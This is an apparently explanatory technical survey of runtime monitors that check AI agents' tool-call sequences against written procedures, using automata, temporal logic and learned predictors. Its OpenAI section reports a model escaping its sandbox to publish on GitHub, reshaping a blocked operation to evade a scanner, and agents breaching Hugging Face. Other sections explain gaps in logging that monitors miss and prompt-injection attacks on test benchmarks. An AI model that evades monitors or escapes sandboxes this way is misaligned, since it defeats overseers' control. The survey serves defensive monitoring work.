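# Runtime monitoring of AI agent action sequences against permitted procedures

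## Agents, action traces and permitted procedures

Runtime monitoring means checking what a program does while it runs, using the events it produces, so that somebody can react before it finishes. An AI agent is a large language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps with little human supervision. The events it produces are actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending an email. Many of these tasks follow a procedure that somebody could write down. For example, a refund procedure might require approval before payment. A monitor is a program separate from the agent that reads the actions in order and returns a verdict or a score on how well they fit the procedure.

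A *trace* is the ordered record of one run's actions, with their arguments and results where the log keeps them. During the run, the monitor has only a *prefix* of the trace, the part from the first action to the latest. Monitoring is difficult mostly because the monitor has to return a result before it sees the next action. A prefix that looks fine may go wrong at the next step, and one that looks odd may be the start of an ordinary job.

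### The agent loop and the monitor's place in it

A language model only produces text, and a program called the *harness* acts on it. In the loop that Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks*, the model proposes a tool call. The harness parses the proposal, runs the tool and appends the result to its next request to the model, which then proposes another call. The log of each round has two events: a call, with the tool's name and arguments, and a return, with the tool's name and result.

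A monitor is strictest when it sits between an agent's proposed tool call and the call's execution. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) describe this as a cycle in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*. The monitor holds back the proposed call and works out what state the environment would be in after it. A policy then maps that state to "allow" or "block". On "allow", the tool runs and the projected state becomes the current one. On "block", the monitor discards the projected state and sends the agent an explanation so it can try something else. Security engineers have called this design a *reference monitor* since 1972.

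A monitor that checks each action after it executes can prevent only later actions. However, it does not delay the agent, and it has the tool's actual result, whereas the reference monitor has only a prediction. Checks can also wait until the run is over, as in RAS-Eval, Fu and colleagues' system for testing agents before deployment.

A monitor depends on what the log exposes, wherever it is placed. In an example from Fu and colleagues, an agent asked to edit a document runs a harmless-sounding script, audit.py. The script creates a directory without authorisation, and a later cleanup step deletes it. The log shows only that the agent ran the script, and the file system looks clean at the end. A monitor that read only the actions would miss the violation, but RAS-Eval catches it because it also inspects the relevant part of the environment during the run.

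### Why single calls are not enough

The simplest permission system checks each call separately. Suppose an agent may back up a customer database and delete old records from it. The records survive in the backup if the agent backs up first, but are lost if it deletes first. Both runs contain the same two calls with the same arguments, so a filter that keeps no memory of earlier calls must return the same verdicts on both. It can forbid deletion altogether or accept both orders. To tell them apart, the monitor must remember whether a backup has already happened.

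Few tools directly support rules that relate several events to one another. Fu and colleagues compared the rule formats of seven benchmarks and rule systems for agents, including their own. Six can express a rule about a single event, but only Claw-Eval and RAS-Eval can directly express one that relates several events. Fu and colleagues have an interest in the result because their own tool is in the comparison. The comparison also covers only what the published rules support directly, and a programmer could build more with enough effort.

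### An agent that handles service tickets

A small procedure illustrates most of the problems. An agent handles service tickets with four actions, and the monitor represents each by a letter, called an *event symbol*: *o* for opening a ticket, *r* for reading a record, *w* for writing to a record, and *c* for closing a ticket.

The agent starts by opening a ticket. It reads records inside the ticket and may write only directly after a read. It may also open a second ticket inside the first, for instance when a billing complaint turns out to need an address correction, and tickets may be nested to any depth. The agent closes the innermost ticket first and may do nothing after closing the outermost one. A *specification* is a formal statement of such rules.

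| Prefix | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| o r w c | complete | The only ticket is closed, and the write came directly after a read |
| o r | unfinished | A close would complete it, and so would a write and then a close |
| o r w w | forbidden | The second write comes after a write |
| o r o r c | unfinished | The inner ticket is closed, the outer one still open |
| o r o r c w | forbidden | The write comes after a close; the earlier reads do not count |
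| o r w c r | forbidden | The agent went on after closing the outermost ticket |

A *viable prefix* is one that at least one continuation would turn into a complete permitted trace. The prefix *o r* is viable, although the agent's later actions could still make the trace forbidden. Adding two writes gives *o r w w*, which is not viable because no later action can remove the second write.

### Forbidden, improbable, or heading for trouble

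The word "anomalous" hides three different questions about a prefix. Do the rules already forbid it? Is it improbable? Will the run end badly?

The specification alone determines whether an action trace breaks a rule. Judging how unusual the trace is requires comparing it with a model of permitted procedures, which engineers usually learn from recorded runs. To predict whether the trace will lead to an outcome such as a corrupted customer account, somebody has to define that outcome separately, because neither the rules nor the frequencies in the recorded runs define it.

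For the ticket agent, whether a run is permitted, how probable it is and whether it ends well are separate questions. A run that nests tickets nine deep breaks no rule, but it is very improbable if the recorded runs never go deeper than two, and it may still end well. Suppose the write tool often times out and the agent habitually writes again, so that *o r w w* is common in the logs. The rules forbid this sequence, but a model trained carelessly on those logs gives it a fairly high probability, and the second write probably does no harm. The sequence *o r w c* is permitted and very ordinary, but it ends badly if the agent wrote the refund to the wrong customer's account.

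A monitor needs different material depending on which question it answers. For the first, someone must write down the rules. The second requires a collection of acceptable runs. The third requires runs with known outcomes, including enough bad ones to learn from, which are often the hardest to obtain.

The first question can also involve probabilities, which makes the confusion worse. Solko-Breslin and colleagues consider a rule that blocks a call to an outside service if the call draws on a user message containing sensitive company information. A classifier gives one earlier message a 0.45 probability of being sensitive and another a 0.25 probability. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.50 to each message treats both as harmless and allows the call. But the call breaks the rule if either message is sensitive. The probability of that is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59, if the two are independent,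 and could be as high as 0.70 if they are not. Their method computes an upper bound that holds whatever the correlation and compares it with a single threshold on the risk of a violation. The bound applies to the probability that the agent is breaking a rule, given uncertain facts about the world, and not to the probability of the action sequence, which in this case (read the messages, call the service) may be entirely routine.

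### Regular, context-free and more complex procedures

A *formal language* is a set of strings over a finite alphabet, and a specification of permitted traces defines one. Computer scientists classify languages by the memory a machine needs to recognise them, so the class of a procedure's language determines what kind of monitor can check it.

On its own, the rule that every write comes directly after a read defines a *regular* language, so a *finite automaton* can check it. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, moves between them as it processes symbols, and has no other memory. Three states are enough for this rule: one for when the last symbol was a read, one for when it was something else or the run has just begun, and one that the automaton enters when a run breaks the rule and never leaves.

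A finite automaton cannot check the full ticket procedure, because tickets may nest to any depth and a fixed number of states cannot count an unlimited number of open tickets. The procedure is *context-free*, meaning that a *context-free grammar*, a set of rewriting rules that each replace a single symbol, can describe it. One of these rules can let the contents of a ticket include another whole ticket. With one kind of ticket, the monitor needs only a counter. If there were billing tickets and shipping tickets, each with its own kind of close, it would need a stack, a memory that returns the latest item first, to determine which close is due. If the ticket software caps nesting at three levels, the procedure is a regular language, because a finite automaton can keep separate states for each level.

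There are also procedures that a context-free grammar cannot describe. For example, a procedure may require an agent to list the records it will change, with no limit on their number, and then change them in the order listed. A stack returns items in reverse order, so a context-free grammar could describe this procedure only if the agent had to change the records in reverse.

This classification applies only to specifications. The process that produces the traces, which includes the agent, its tools and its environment, need not belong to the same class as the rules it should follow.

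### Where the methods come from

Most of the techniques are older than language-model agents. Runtime verification, a branch of software engineering named after a 2001 workshop, builds monitors from formal rules and runs them against live programs. Early work at NASA's Ames Research Center was aimed at spacecraft and rovers. One of the field's standard examples, the rule that a method must release every lock it acquires, has nearly the same nested structure as the ticket rule. Intrusion detection contributed the practice of recording what programs normally do, chiefly the requests they make to the operating system, and flagging departures from it. Process mining, which developed around business software, reconstructs procedures from event logs and predicts how open cases will end. Parsing, which comes from compilers and linguistics, supplies algorithms that read a string one symbol at a time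 and track whether, and with what probability, it can still become a complete sentence.

Of the four, intrusion detection has dealt the most with opponents who adapt to the monitor, and that experience is now relevant to agents.

### A deployed monitor at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), a post of 20 July, describes a deployed monitor for whole action sequences. The company had allowed limited internal use of a model built to work on its own for very long periods, and the model did things that pre-deployment evaluations had not caught. In one case, it was told to post results only to Slack, but it got around its sandbox, the closed environment meant to block outside access, and published them on GitHub. In another, after a scanner blocked an attempt to access private solutions, the model rearranged the operation so that the scanner no longer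 recognised it. The model's comments and reasoning described evading the scanner as the purpose.

OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve. The scanner case supports this. The GitHub case supports it less clearly, because publishing there by itself broke the instructions, so a good enough check on single calls might have stopped it.

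OpenAI paused access, added several safeguards and then restored limited access. One safeguard is a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm was false. To test the safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated all the misses as low in severity. One miss was a command that would have killed every process the model had permission to kill. It timed out without executing, so the low rating may partly reflect luck. The replays also did not always reproduce the original behaviour, so the before-and-after comparison is imprecise.

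The post omits most of what an engineer would want in order to judge the monitor: how many environments the replay covered, what share of bad actions the monitor caught, how often it interrupted acceptable runs, what level of suspicion triggers a pause, and how it reaches its judgement. OpenAI says the first version was deliberately conservative and that it has continued tuning the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, so false alarms were evidently a nuisance. It is also unclear which of the three questions the monitor answers. Looking for signs of a bypassed constraint sounds closest to the first, though without a written specification.

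The trade outlet SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that an earlier OpenAI monitor for internal coding agents raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts over five months, across tens of millions of trajectories. Many of the alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. The alert rate was therefore no more than about one in 10,000 trajectories, but calculating a false-alarm rate would require knowing how many alerts were mistaken. The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately, though this doesn't show how many cases went both unreported and unflagged.

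Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step. The classifiers pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of events. OpenAI said this adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. The company published a fuller description, *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), on 29 October. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*, a language model reviews an agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and does so at the end of each turn for the most sensitive internal work. Trained classifiers and language models make the judgement, and neither news account mentions a grammar or a formal list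 of permitted sequences.

NDTV Profit also reports that OpenAI tested the strengthened system by replaying an incident in which its agents had escaped a sandbox and later breached the software platform Hugging Face. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI had strengthened the system after that incident, so its engineers were testing it on a case they already knew. A live case in September is better evidence. The system flagged a model in training within 15 minutes of it reaching the internet from an environment that should have been offline, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

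## Turning an agent's log into a sequence of symbols

Automata and grammars work on symbols, but an agent's harness logs tool names, arguments, results and free text. A monitor built on an automaton or a grammar therefore needs a function that maps each logged step to a symbol from a finite alphabet. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues write this function as φ in *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026). For a run with logged steps m₁, m₂, …, m_T, the monitor receives the sequence φ(m₁), φ(m₂), …, φ(m_T). If φ maps two steps to the same symbol, the monitor cannot distinguish them, even if their effects differed.

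Suppose a customer asks for a new address and a new payment card. The ticket agent's log might have these six steps, with three possible versions of φ on the right:

| Logged call | Result | Tool name | Tool and status | Tool and argument class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| open_ticket(4812) | ok | o | o-ok | o |
| get_record(733, contact) | ok | r | r-ok | r-contact |
| update_record(733, contact) | timeout | w | w-fail | w-contact |
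| get_record(733, payment) | ok | r | r-ok | r-payment |
| update_record(733, payment) | ok | w | w-ok | w-payment |
| close_ticket(4812) | ok | c | c-ok | c |

The address change timed out, and the agent closed the ticket without retrying it. If the symbols record only tool names, the run is *o r w r w c*, an ordinary permitted trace. If they also record each call's status, the trace shows a failed write, but the later read and successful write look like a retry. If they record the argument class (here, the table) instead of the status, the trace shows one write to each table and no failure. The trace shows that the address change never succeeded only if each symbol includes both the status and the table.

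### How much detail a symbol should carry

For written rules, φ is too coarse exactly when a forbidden trace and a permitted trace can produce the same sequence of symbols. An engineer can therefore work out from the rules how much detail φ must keep. If a rule depends on whether a write failed, φ must give failed and successful writes different symbols. Detail that no rule depends on is harmless but makes the automaton larger.

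A model learned from recorded runs, by contrast, needs enough observations of each symbol. The tool names in the example give 4 symbols, and adding both status and table gives 12. A thousand six-step runs contain 5,000 pairs of adjacent symbols. With 4 symbols there are 16 possible pairs, each observed about 312 times on average. With 12 symbols there are 144, each observed about 35 times. If the company had 50 tables instead of two, there would be 204 symbols and more than 41,000 possible pairs, so most pairs would never occur in the logs. The monitor would have no way to distinguish a suspicious new pair from one that was missing only because the logs were too short.

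Cho and colleagues prove a bound on the error in next-symbol probabilities estimated from such counts. Ignoring smoothing and a logarithmic term, the bound is proportional to the size of the alphabet and shrinks with the square root of the number of times the current symbol has occurred. Going from 4 to 12 symbols with the same logs makes the bound roughly five times as large (3 × √3). This is a worst case, and the actual loss of accuracy may be much smaller, since agents use a few symbol pairs heavily and most others hardly at all.

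### Extraction rules, learned labels and phases

Cho and colleagues wrote extraction rules for twelve public datasets of agent runs and applied them in order of priority. If a message contains a tool call, the symbol is the tool's name. Otherwise, the rules use an action tag in the text or, if there is none, a command in a code block. If nothing matches, the symbol combines the sender's role with the content type. Their φ therefore assigns symbols to user and model messages as well as to actions.

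The resulting alphabets have between 6 and 42 symbols. The smallest comes from phone-app runs whose logs record only a few gestures and an end marker. Telecoms customer service has the largest, because its tools cover network diagnostics, SIM cards and billing. SWE-agent, which fixes reported software bugs, writes its commands in code blocks, so its logs have no tool names to copy. Cho and colleagues instead sort the commands into search, navigate, edit, execute and submit. Adding user and assistant messages, and a suffix for the type of message, gives 24 symbols.

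They also tested whether the level of detail matters, using four versions of φ. On the two coding datasets for which they tabulate results, three of the versions produced alphabets of the same size and identical scores. The informative comparison is between a coarse φ, which records only who sent each message, and their default. They measured how well a predictor separated failed runs from successful ones by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one. On SWE-smith, a set of synthetic coding tasks, the coarse φ scored 0.688 and the default 0.692. On SWE-agent, the coarse φ had 2 symbols and scored 0.663, while the default had 18 and scored 0.659. (Why 18 here and 24 elsewhere is unclear.)

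It would be surprising if two symbols carried as much information as eighteen. In a separate experiment, Cho and colleagues found that the length of a SWE-agent run alone predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.659, so the granularity test may have measured little more than length. Across all twelve datasets, they report that the default matched or beat the coarse version on ten. The default gained between 0.05 and 0.20 on four datasets where roles alone left at most three symbols, and the difference was below 0.05 on the others. They also state that only nine of the datasets have usable outcome labels, which is hard to reconcile with a comparison across twelve.

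Cho and colleagues conclude that their method is robust to the choice of φ. That's plausible for predicting task failure, but the conclusion does not extend to detecting violations, because the test included no rules for the agent to break. They also found that the automaton they built from the symbols could replay at least 99.9% of the steps in new runs at every level of detail. This is weak evidence of robustness, since a coarser alphabet makes almost any run easier to replay.

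Extraction rules of this kind require someone who knows the domain. PrefixGuard (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a monitor that warns of task failure, automates more of this work. It first converts each step to a record called a StepView, which has seven fields: metadata, observation, action, tool, arguments, result and status. Once for each benchmark, a language model looks at twelve sample steps and proposes how to fill these fields from the raw log. Software checks the proposal's format and whether the source fields are valid. The mapping then stays fixed, so no language model runs during monitoring.

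PrefixGuard next turns the text of the record into 4,096 numbers that weight words and word pairs by how distinctive they are. A small neural network uses these numbers to assign a probability to each of 16 event labels, or 32 for TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The network learns the labels instead of using predefined ones. It is trained jointly with a second network that predicts failure from the sequence, so steps share a label when grouping them helps the prediction.

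A read and a write may therefore have the same label, in which case such an alphabet can't express the ticket agent's rule about writes. Huang and colleagues had to attach facts about the actual tool calls to the model they had learned from the labels in order to check rules for a simulated retail agent.

Reducing a step to a label also loses information. To measure how much this affects prediction, Huang and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor directly on the 4,096 numbers. They compared the two using AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises how well a score picks out the prefixes that precede a failure. The version without labels had a higher average AUPRC on all four benchmarks, by 0.36 points on WebArena, 1.26 on TerminalBench, 1.37 on SkillsBench and 2.38 on τ²-Bench. The gap on τ²-Bench was about 6 points for predicting failure within three steps,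 but 0.2 points for predicting failure at any later time.

Using a true sequence of symbols probably worsens prediction more than these figures suggest, because the predictor received the probabilities of all the labels at each step. When Huang and colleagues gave it only the most likely label, its AUPRC for failure within three steps on SkillsBench fell from 0.591 to 0.556. They did not retrain it for the new input, which may explain part of the drop.

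LivePlan, the monitor that Liu, Dehghan and colleagues present in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents* (2026), records the actions of bug-fixing agents at two levels of detail. It maps each action to one of four phases: navigation, reproduction (making the bug occur), patching and validation. It also keeps a graph of the distinct actions, linked in the order the agent took them. The phase sequence is enough to detect that an agent is about to submit a patch it has not validated, or has spent too many steps navigating. LivePlan needs the graph to detect that an agent keeps repeating one command, because ten different searches and one search repeated ten times produce the same phases.

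LivePlan assigns these symbols before the action executes and discards them if it blocks the action. The symbol for a proposed action therefore cannot include the action's status, though the symbols for earlier actions can.

In *Cadence*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran LivePlan with a different agent on 300 bug-fixing tasks. The agent failed 152 of them, and in 35 of those no rule fired. Two experts examined the 35 and found that the agent had edited the wrong code, written faulty logic or fixed only part of the bug. LivePlan can miss such errors because a patch to the wrong function has the same phase as a correct one. Wang and colleagues were arguing for their own monitor, but the explanation is convincing. For the other 117 failures, the result shows only that at least one rule fired, possibly for reasons unrelated to the failure.

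### When the log and the actions do not match

So far, each logged step has stood for one action. But a single shell command can perform several actions, and different calls can perform the same action. An agent can read a file through a dedicated tool, a shell command or one field of a larger request, and a rule about reading files should treat all three alike. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts such calls to a common form. Its monitor enforces written rules on agents that use *skills*, which are packages of instructions, scripts and tools. The monitor represents each event by its action, its named arguments, whether it succeeded, and a limited extract of the output.

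A single command can also have many effects. In Cho and colleagues' alphabet for SWE-smith, the shell tool is a single activity, so a command that lists a directory and one that deletes it get the same symbol. VIGIL recovers more detail by using a catalogue of common commands and parsing the Python, shell and JavaScript scripts that come with the task. If a script reads a customer record and then updates it, φ can return *r w* for the one logged call. But the source code may not show what a script does on a particular run, because the script may take only one of two branches or download its instructions when it starts.

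Li and colleagues explicitly assume that the collector, the component that records the agent's tool calls, is complete. VIGIL cannot monitor anything that never surfaces as a tool call, such as computation inside an opaque script. It also treats the trace as a closed world, meaning it assumes that any event missing from the trace did not happen. This lets the monitor conclude that a run with no network event obeyed a ban on network access. If a script opened a connection that the collector did not record, that conclusion is wrong and nothing in the trace reveals the error.

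A missing event can cause either kind of error. If the log loses the second read from *o r w r w c*, the monitor gets *o r w w c* and raises a false alarm. If the agent writes twice in a row and the log loses one of the writes, the monitor gets *o r w c* and misses the violation.

Cho and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of how often an automaton detects such gaps. They altered test traces by one symbol and checked whether their automaton still accepted them. On every dataset, it rejected at least 90% of traces with one symbol inserted or two adjacent symbols swapped. With one symbol deleted, it rejected between 61% and 98%, depending on the dataset. A rejection does not show whether the agent skipped a step or the step was not logged. Numbering events at the source would help distinguish these cases, provided every action gets a number.

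Parallel calls have no true order, but a log has to list them in some order. VIGIL's traces also put all events in a single sequence. Suppose the ticket agent sends a read and a write to the harness together. The log may list them as *r w*, which is permitted, or *w r*, which is not, depending on which call finished first. A monitor can check every order for small batches, but five calls already have 120 possible orders. Its designer must also choose whether all the orders have to be permitted or at least one.

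For the ticket agent, a better choice than either is to treat the write as having no read before it, even if the log lists the read first. The agent is presumably meant to read first so that it knows what is in the record, and here it composed the write before it had the result of the read. Treating the write this way requires the log to record when the model proposed each call as well as when the tool returned. An agent that interleaves two whole tasks raises a related problem on a larger scale.

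Finally, if a language model assigns the symbols, some may be wrong. Suppose it mislabels 2% of steps, independently of one another. TerminalBench runs average about 37 steps, so just over half of them would contain at least one wrong label. A single wrong label can cause a false alarm, as when the model mistakes the read in *o r w c* for a write and produces *o w w c*. The text of a step can also influence its label, including text an attacker has planted in a tool's output.

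PrefixGuard avoids calling a language model at every step, but a mistake in its fixed mapping would affect every step of the same kind. For example, a mapping could take the status from a valid but wrong field and still pass a format check, and every failed write would then look successful. Huang and colleagues' approach still makes such a mistake easier to find, because an engineer can compare a few dozen converted steps with the raw log before deploying the monitor.

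## Checking a partial run against written rules

The simplest check on a partial run gives a yes-or-no answer. Let L be the set of complete traces that the specification permits, and let u be the prefix so far, already converted to symbols. The prefix passes if it is viable, meaning that uv is in L for some continuation v, which may be empty. The check therefore fails a run at the first action that leaves no permitted way to finish, and not before. Every longer prefix also fails, so the monitor never has to withdraw an alarm.

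Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, apply this test to each tool call an agent proposes. Their policy engine executes a call only if the calls so far, plus the new one, are the start of a sequence the policy allows.

The check has to consider all the rules together. Suppose the ticket agent may write only directly after a read, may read at most twice in a run, and must write at least once. After *o r r o*, the agent can still meet each rule on its own, but it can't meet all three, because a write now needs another read and the agent has already used both of its reads. A monitor with a separate checker for each rule would let this run continue. Testing the rules for contradictions beforehand would not help, since *o r w c* satisfies all three.

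### Violated, satisfied and still open

Separate checkers are still useful because they show which rule is violated or at risk. Each returns one of three verdicts. A rule is *violated* if every continuation of the run breaks it, *satisfied* if every continuation keeps it, and *still open* if the outcome depends on later actions.

| Rule, taken alone | After o | After o r | After o r w w |
|---|---|---|---|
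| Every write comes directly after a read | still open | still open | violated |
| The run includes at least one read | still open | satisfied | satisfied |
| The agent closes every ticket it opens | still open | still open | still open |

The third rule can't be decided until the run ends. An unclosed ticket is not yet a violation, because the agent could still close it. Even if all tickets are closed, the agent could open another (a separate rule forbids continuing after the outermost close).

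A rule that is "still open" may or may not hold if the run stops there. After *o r*, the rule about writes would hold, but the rule about closing tickets would not. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, split the open verdict in two, according to whether the rule holds on the current prefix. This provisional verdict becomes final when the session ends. During the run, their monitor blocks only permanent violations. They prove that blocking during the run and auditing afterwards find the same violations if each violation of a rule shows up as permanent in some prefix. This condition is met by the rule about writes but not by the rule about closing tickets.

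There are two ways to enforce such an obligation. The monitor can treat the agent's attempt to finish as an action and refuse it while a ticket is open, although this doesn't help if the agent crashes. Alternatively, the rule can set a deadline, such as closing each ticket within 20 actions. A ticket still open at the 21st action is then a permanent violation.

### From a formula to an automaton

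Temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf, adds operators about later positions to ordinary propositional logic. X p means that there is a next position and p holds there. G p means that p holds from here to the end, and F p that it holds at some point from here on. The ordering rule for writes becomes

¬w ∧ G(X w → r).

The first part prevents the run from starting with a write. The second requires every later write to come immediately after a read.

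We can turn this formula into an automaton by working out what the rest of the trace must satisfy after each symbol. At the start, it must satisfy the whole formula. We call this state N, for "no write next". If the agent writes in N, it breaks the rule. If it reads, the next symbol can be anything and only G(X w → r) remains, which gives a second state, A, for "any symbol next". If it opens or closes a ticket, the next symbol must not be a write, so the automaton stays in N. The same reasoning from A gives the rest of the table.

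| State | o or c | r | w |
|---|---|---|---|
| N: no write next | N | A | violated |
| A: any symbol next | N | A | N |
| violated | violated | violated | violated |

On *o r w w*, the automaton starts in N, stays there after the open, and moves to A after the read. The first write takes it back to N and the second to "violated". The run may end in either N or A. In a larger automaton, software works backwards from the states where a run may end and marks every state that cannot reach one of them. If the automaton enters a marked state, the prefix is no longer viable. The marking is done before deployment, so at runtime the monitor only looks up one table entry per action.

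### Nested tickets and customer numbers

Every LTLf formula has an equivalent finite automaton, so LTLf can't express the full ticket procedure, in which tickets may nest to any depth.

The nearest LTLf formula, G(o → F c), requires a close at some point after every open. It accepts *o o c* because the single close satisfies this requirement for both opens.

First-order temporal logic removes this problem by letting symbols carry data. The rule ∀x G(open(x) → F close(x)) requires a close for each ticket number, so closing ticket 2 doesn't satisfy the rule for ticket 1. Another rule can enforce the nesting by forbidding a ticket from being closed while a later one is still open. The monitor must then store the numbers of all open tickets, so its memory grows as more tickets are open at once, and it is no longer a finite automaton.

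A rule that uses the data in each call can also connect two calls about the same customer. If the agent reads customer 733's record and then writes to customer 734's, the symbols are still *r w*, but a first-order rule can require that the write follow a read of the same customer number.

### What the monitors decide at each call

AgentSpec (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) has one of the simplest designs. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In one example, when the agent is about to transfer money, the rule checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user to confirm. Other responses are to stop, run a different action or have a language model re-examine the plan. AgentSpec does not search for permitted continuations. If a rule depends on an earlier call, someone has to write a condition that looks up that call.

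Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on risky code, household robots and self-driving cars. It prevented over 90% of the unsafe code executions, all the hazardous actions in ten categories of robot task, and every traffic violation in the driving scenarios. It added only milliseconds of delay. The benchmarks concentrate on hazards, so they barely measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary work.

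*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which bases each decision on the whole history. Developers write rules such as Before (the agent must identify the customer before it looks up an order) and After (the agent must close a file after opening it). Agent-C combines the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call into one logical formula and passes it to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any assignment of values makes a formula true. If none does, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another. The query has to allow for later calls, because otherwise the After rule would block every attempt to open a file. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C adds an end marker to the trace and queries the solver again, so that a file left open now counts as a violation.

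With open-weight models, Agent-C can back up and regenerate only the offending part of a call. With commercial models, it has to send the whole prompt again, so each rejected call adds the delay of another model request.

On τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated retail and airline customer service, Agent-C raised compliance from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Task completion rose from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Kamath and colleagues count a task as completed only if the agent also followed the policy, so some of this gain may come from tasks the agents were already finishing while breaking a rule. On the retail tasks, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B completed 53.3% with Agent-C, 37.4% with AgentSpec and 25.5% with neither. The perfect compliance scores are less surprising given that the solver rejects any call that breaks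 a formula, and they don't show that the formulas match the policy.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) uses a single first-order temporal language for both audit and enforcement. The audit checks all the rules on the finished trace and computes a score, which is the weight of the satisfied rules divided by the total weight. During a run, the program adds each proposed call to the trace so far and executes the call unless the extended trace definitively violates a rule. Rules that a partial trace cannot decide, such as "every search must eventually lead to a citation", wait for the audit, so AgentLTL can record that an agent finished without satisfying them but cannot prevent it.

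*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate a manual written for people into temporal rules about the order of calls and constraints on their arguments. In its travel example, the agent must check the distance before booking, may not book a flight for a trip under 500 km, and may book business class only if the trip is urgent and economy is full. Software then converts the temporal rules into a graph in which each node holds the requirements that remain, as in the automaton above.

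A prefix may be viable only because a favorable tool result could still let the run comply with the rules, and the agent doesn't control what its tools return. To account for this, MENTOR's graph also separates the agent's calls from the tools' results and treats the tools as an opponent in a game.

For each point in the graph, MENTOR marks which calls are unsafe and which make progress on an open duty. If it blocks a call, it sends the agent the relevant passage of the manual and suggests another call, such as the missing distance check. If a call is allowed but a duty remains open, MENTOR adds a reminder to the result. It prevents the agent from finishing until the duties are met or the agent reaches its call limit.

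Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and report the probability that all five runs succeed. MANTRA, a benchmark by the same team, supplied four of the domains:

| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini alone | With MENTOR | Haiku 4.5 alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
| τ²-retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| τ²-airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

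With 43 to 57 tasks per domain, the standard errors are five to eight points, so some of the smaller gains could be chance. The largest gains came on AgentOrca, a benchmark from another team. Llama 3.1 alone scored 0% in both banking and healthcare, and with MENTOR's advice it scored 76% and 85%. The score doesn't separate compliance from task completion. Anand and colleagues describe the added delay as negligible. MENTOR needs a language model to interpret the task and any free-text results, and using that model cost at most 1.2 US cents per MANTRA task.

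For each task, Sapien has a language model write a new policy from the user's request and the tool documentation, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have planted. This takes two model calls before work begins. The policy is a regular expression over tool calls, with conditions on their arguments and results, and Sapien compiles it into an automaton. If the user asks the agent to pay an Acme invoice, the policy can require it to list the invoices, then pay an amount that appears on one from Acme.

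Tiffany and colleagues tested Sapien by assuming that an attacker controls the agent completely, then looking for any sequence of calls that the policy permits and that achieves the attacker's goal. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads, Sapien's policies ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks, compared with 83–87% for a simple list of allowed tools. On the longer tasks of Toolathlon, Sapien ruled out 65% of 212 attacks, compared with 32% for the list. Agents using Sapien completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents with no policy.

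### Blocking and advice

A monitor that detects a violation can stop the run, refuse the call or suggest a better one. Elkoussy and Perez compared stopping runs and refusing calls, using seven models and 12 synthetic workflows that require 2 to 50 calls to simple arithmetic tools. Each model made 360 runs in each of three settings. In the first, nothing intervened. In the second, "block-and-warn", AgentLTL refused a violating call with a warning but allowed it if the agent repeated it exactly. In the third, "soft-block", AgentLTL ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

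Block-and-warn raised the compliance scores of five models, with the largest gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 0.60 to 0.87. The two models whose scores fell, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B, had the highest scores without it. The share of correct answers rose by 1.9 percentage points on average. Soft-block gave the lowest score for three models according to the table, but four according to the text. Kimi-K2.6's score fell from 0.83 to 0.72, because a run that has ended can't recover from an early mistake.

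Compliance in this test means agreement with rules generated from a reference run, which can be stricter than the job requires. With no enforcement, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the correct answer in 94% of runs but passed only 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. In a real deployment, someone would have to decide whether that order mattered before letting a monitor block calls that violate it.

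MENTOR's experiments give some evidence that agents do better when a monitor gives advice than when it only refuses calls. Anand and colleagues wrote AgentSpec's rules with their own translation process, which makes the comparison fairer than usual, though the two systems can't express exactly the same rules. With Gemma 4 as the agent, the score on the Operations domain was 51% with no monitor, 62% with AgentSpec and 72% with MENTOR's advice. On τ²-retail, the scores were 16%, 19% and 40%. When monitors only blocked calls, agents often proposed the same call repeatedly.

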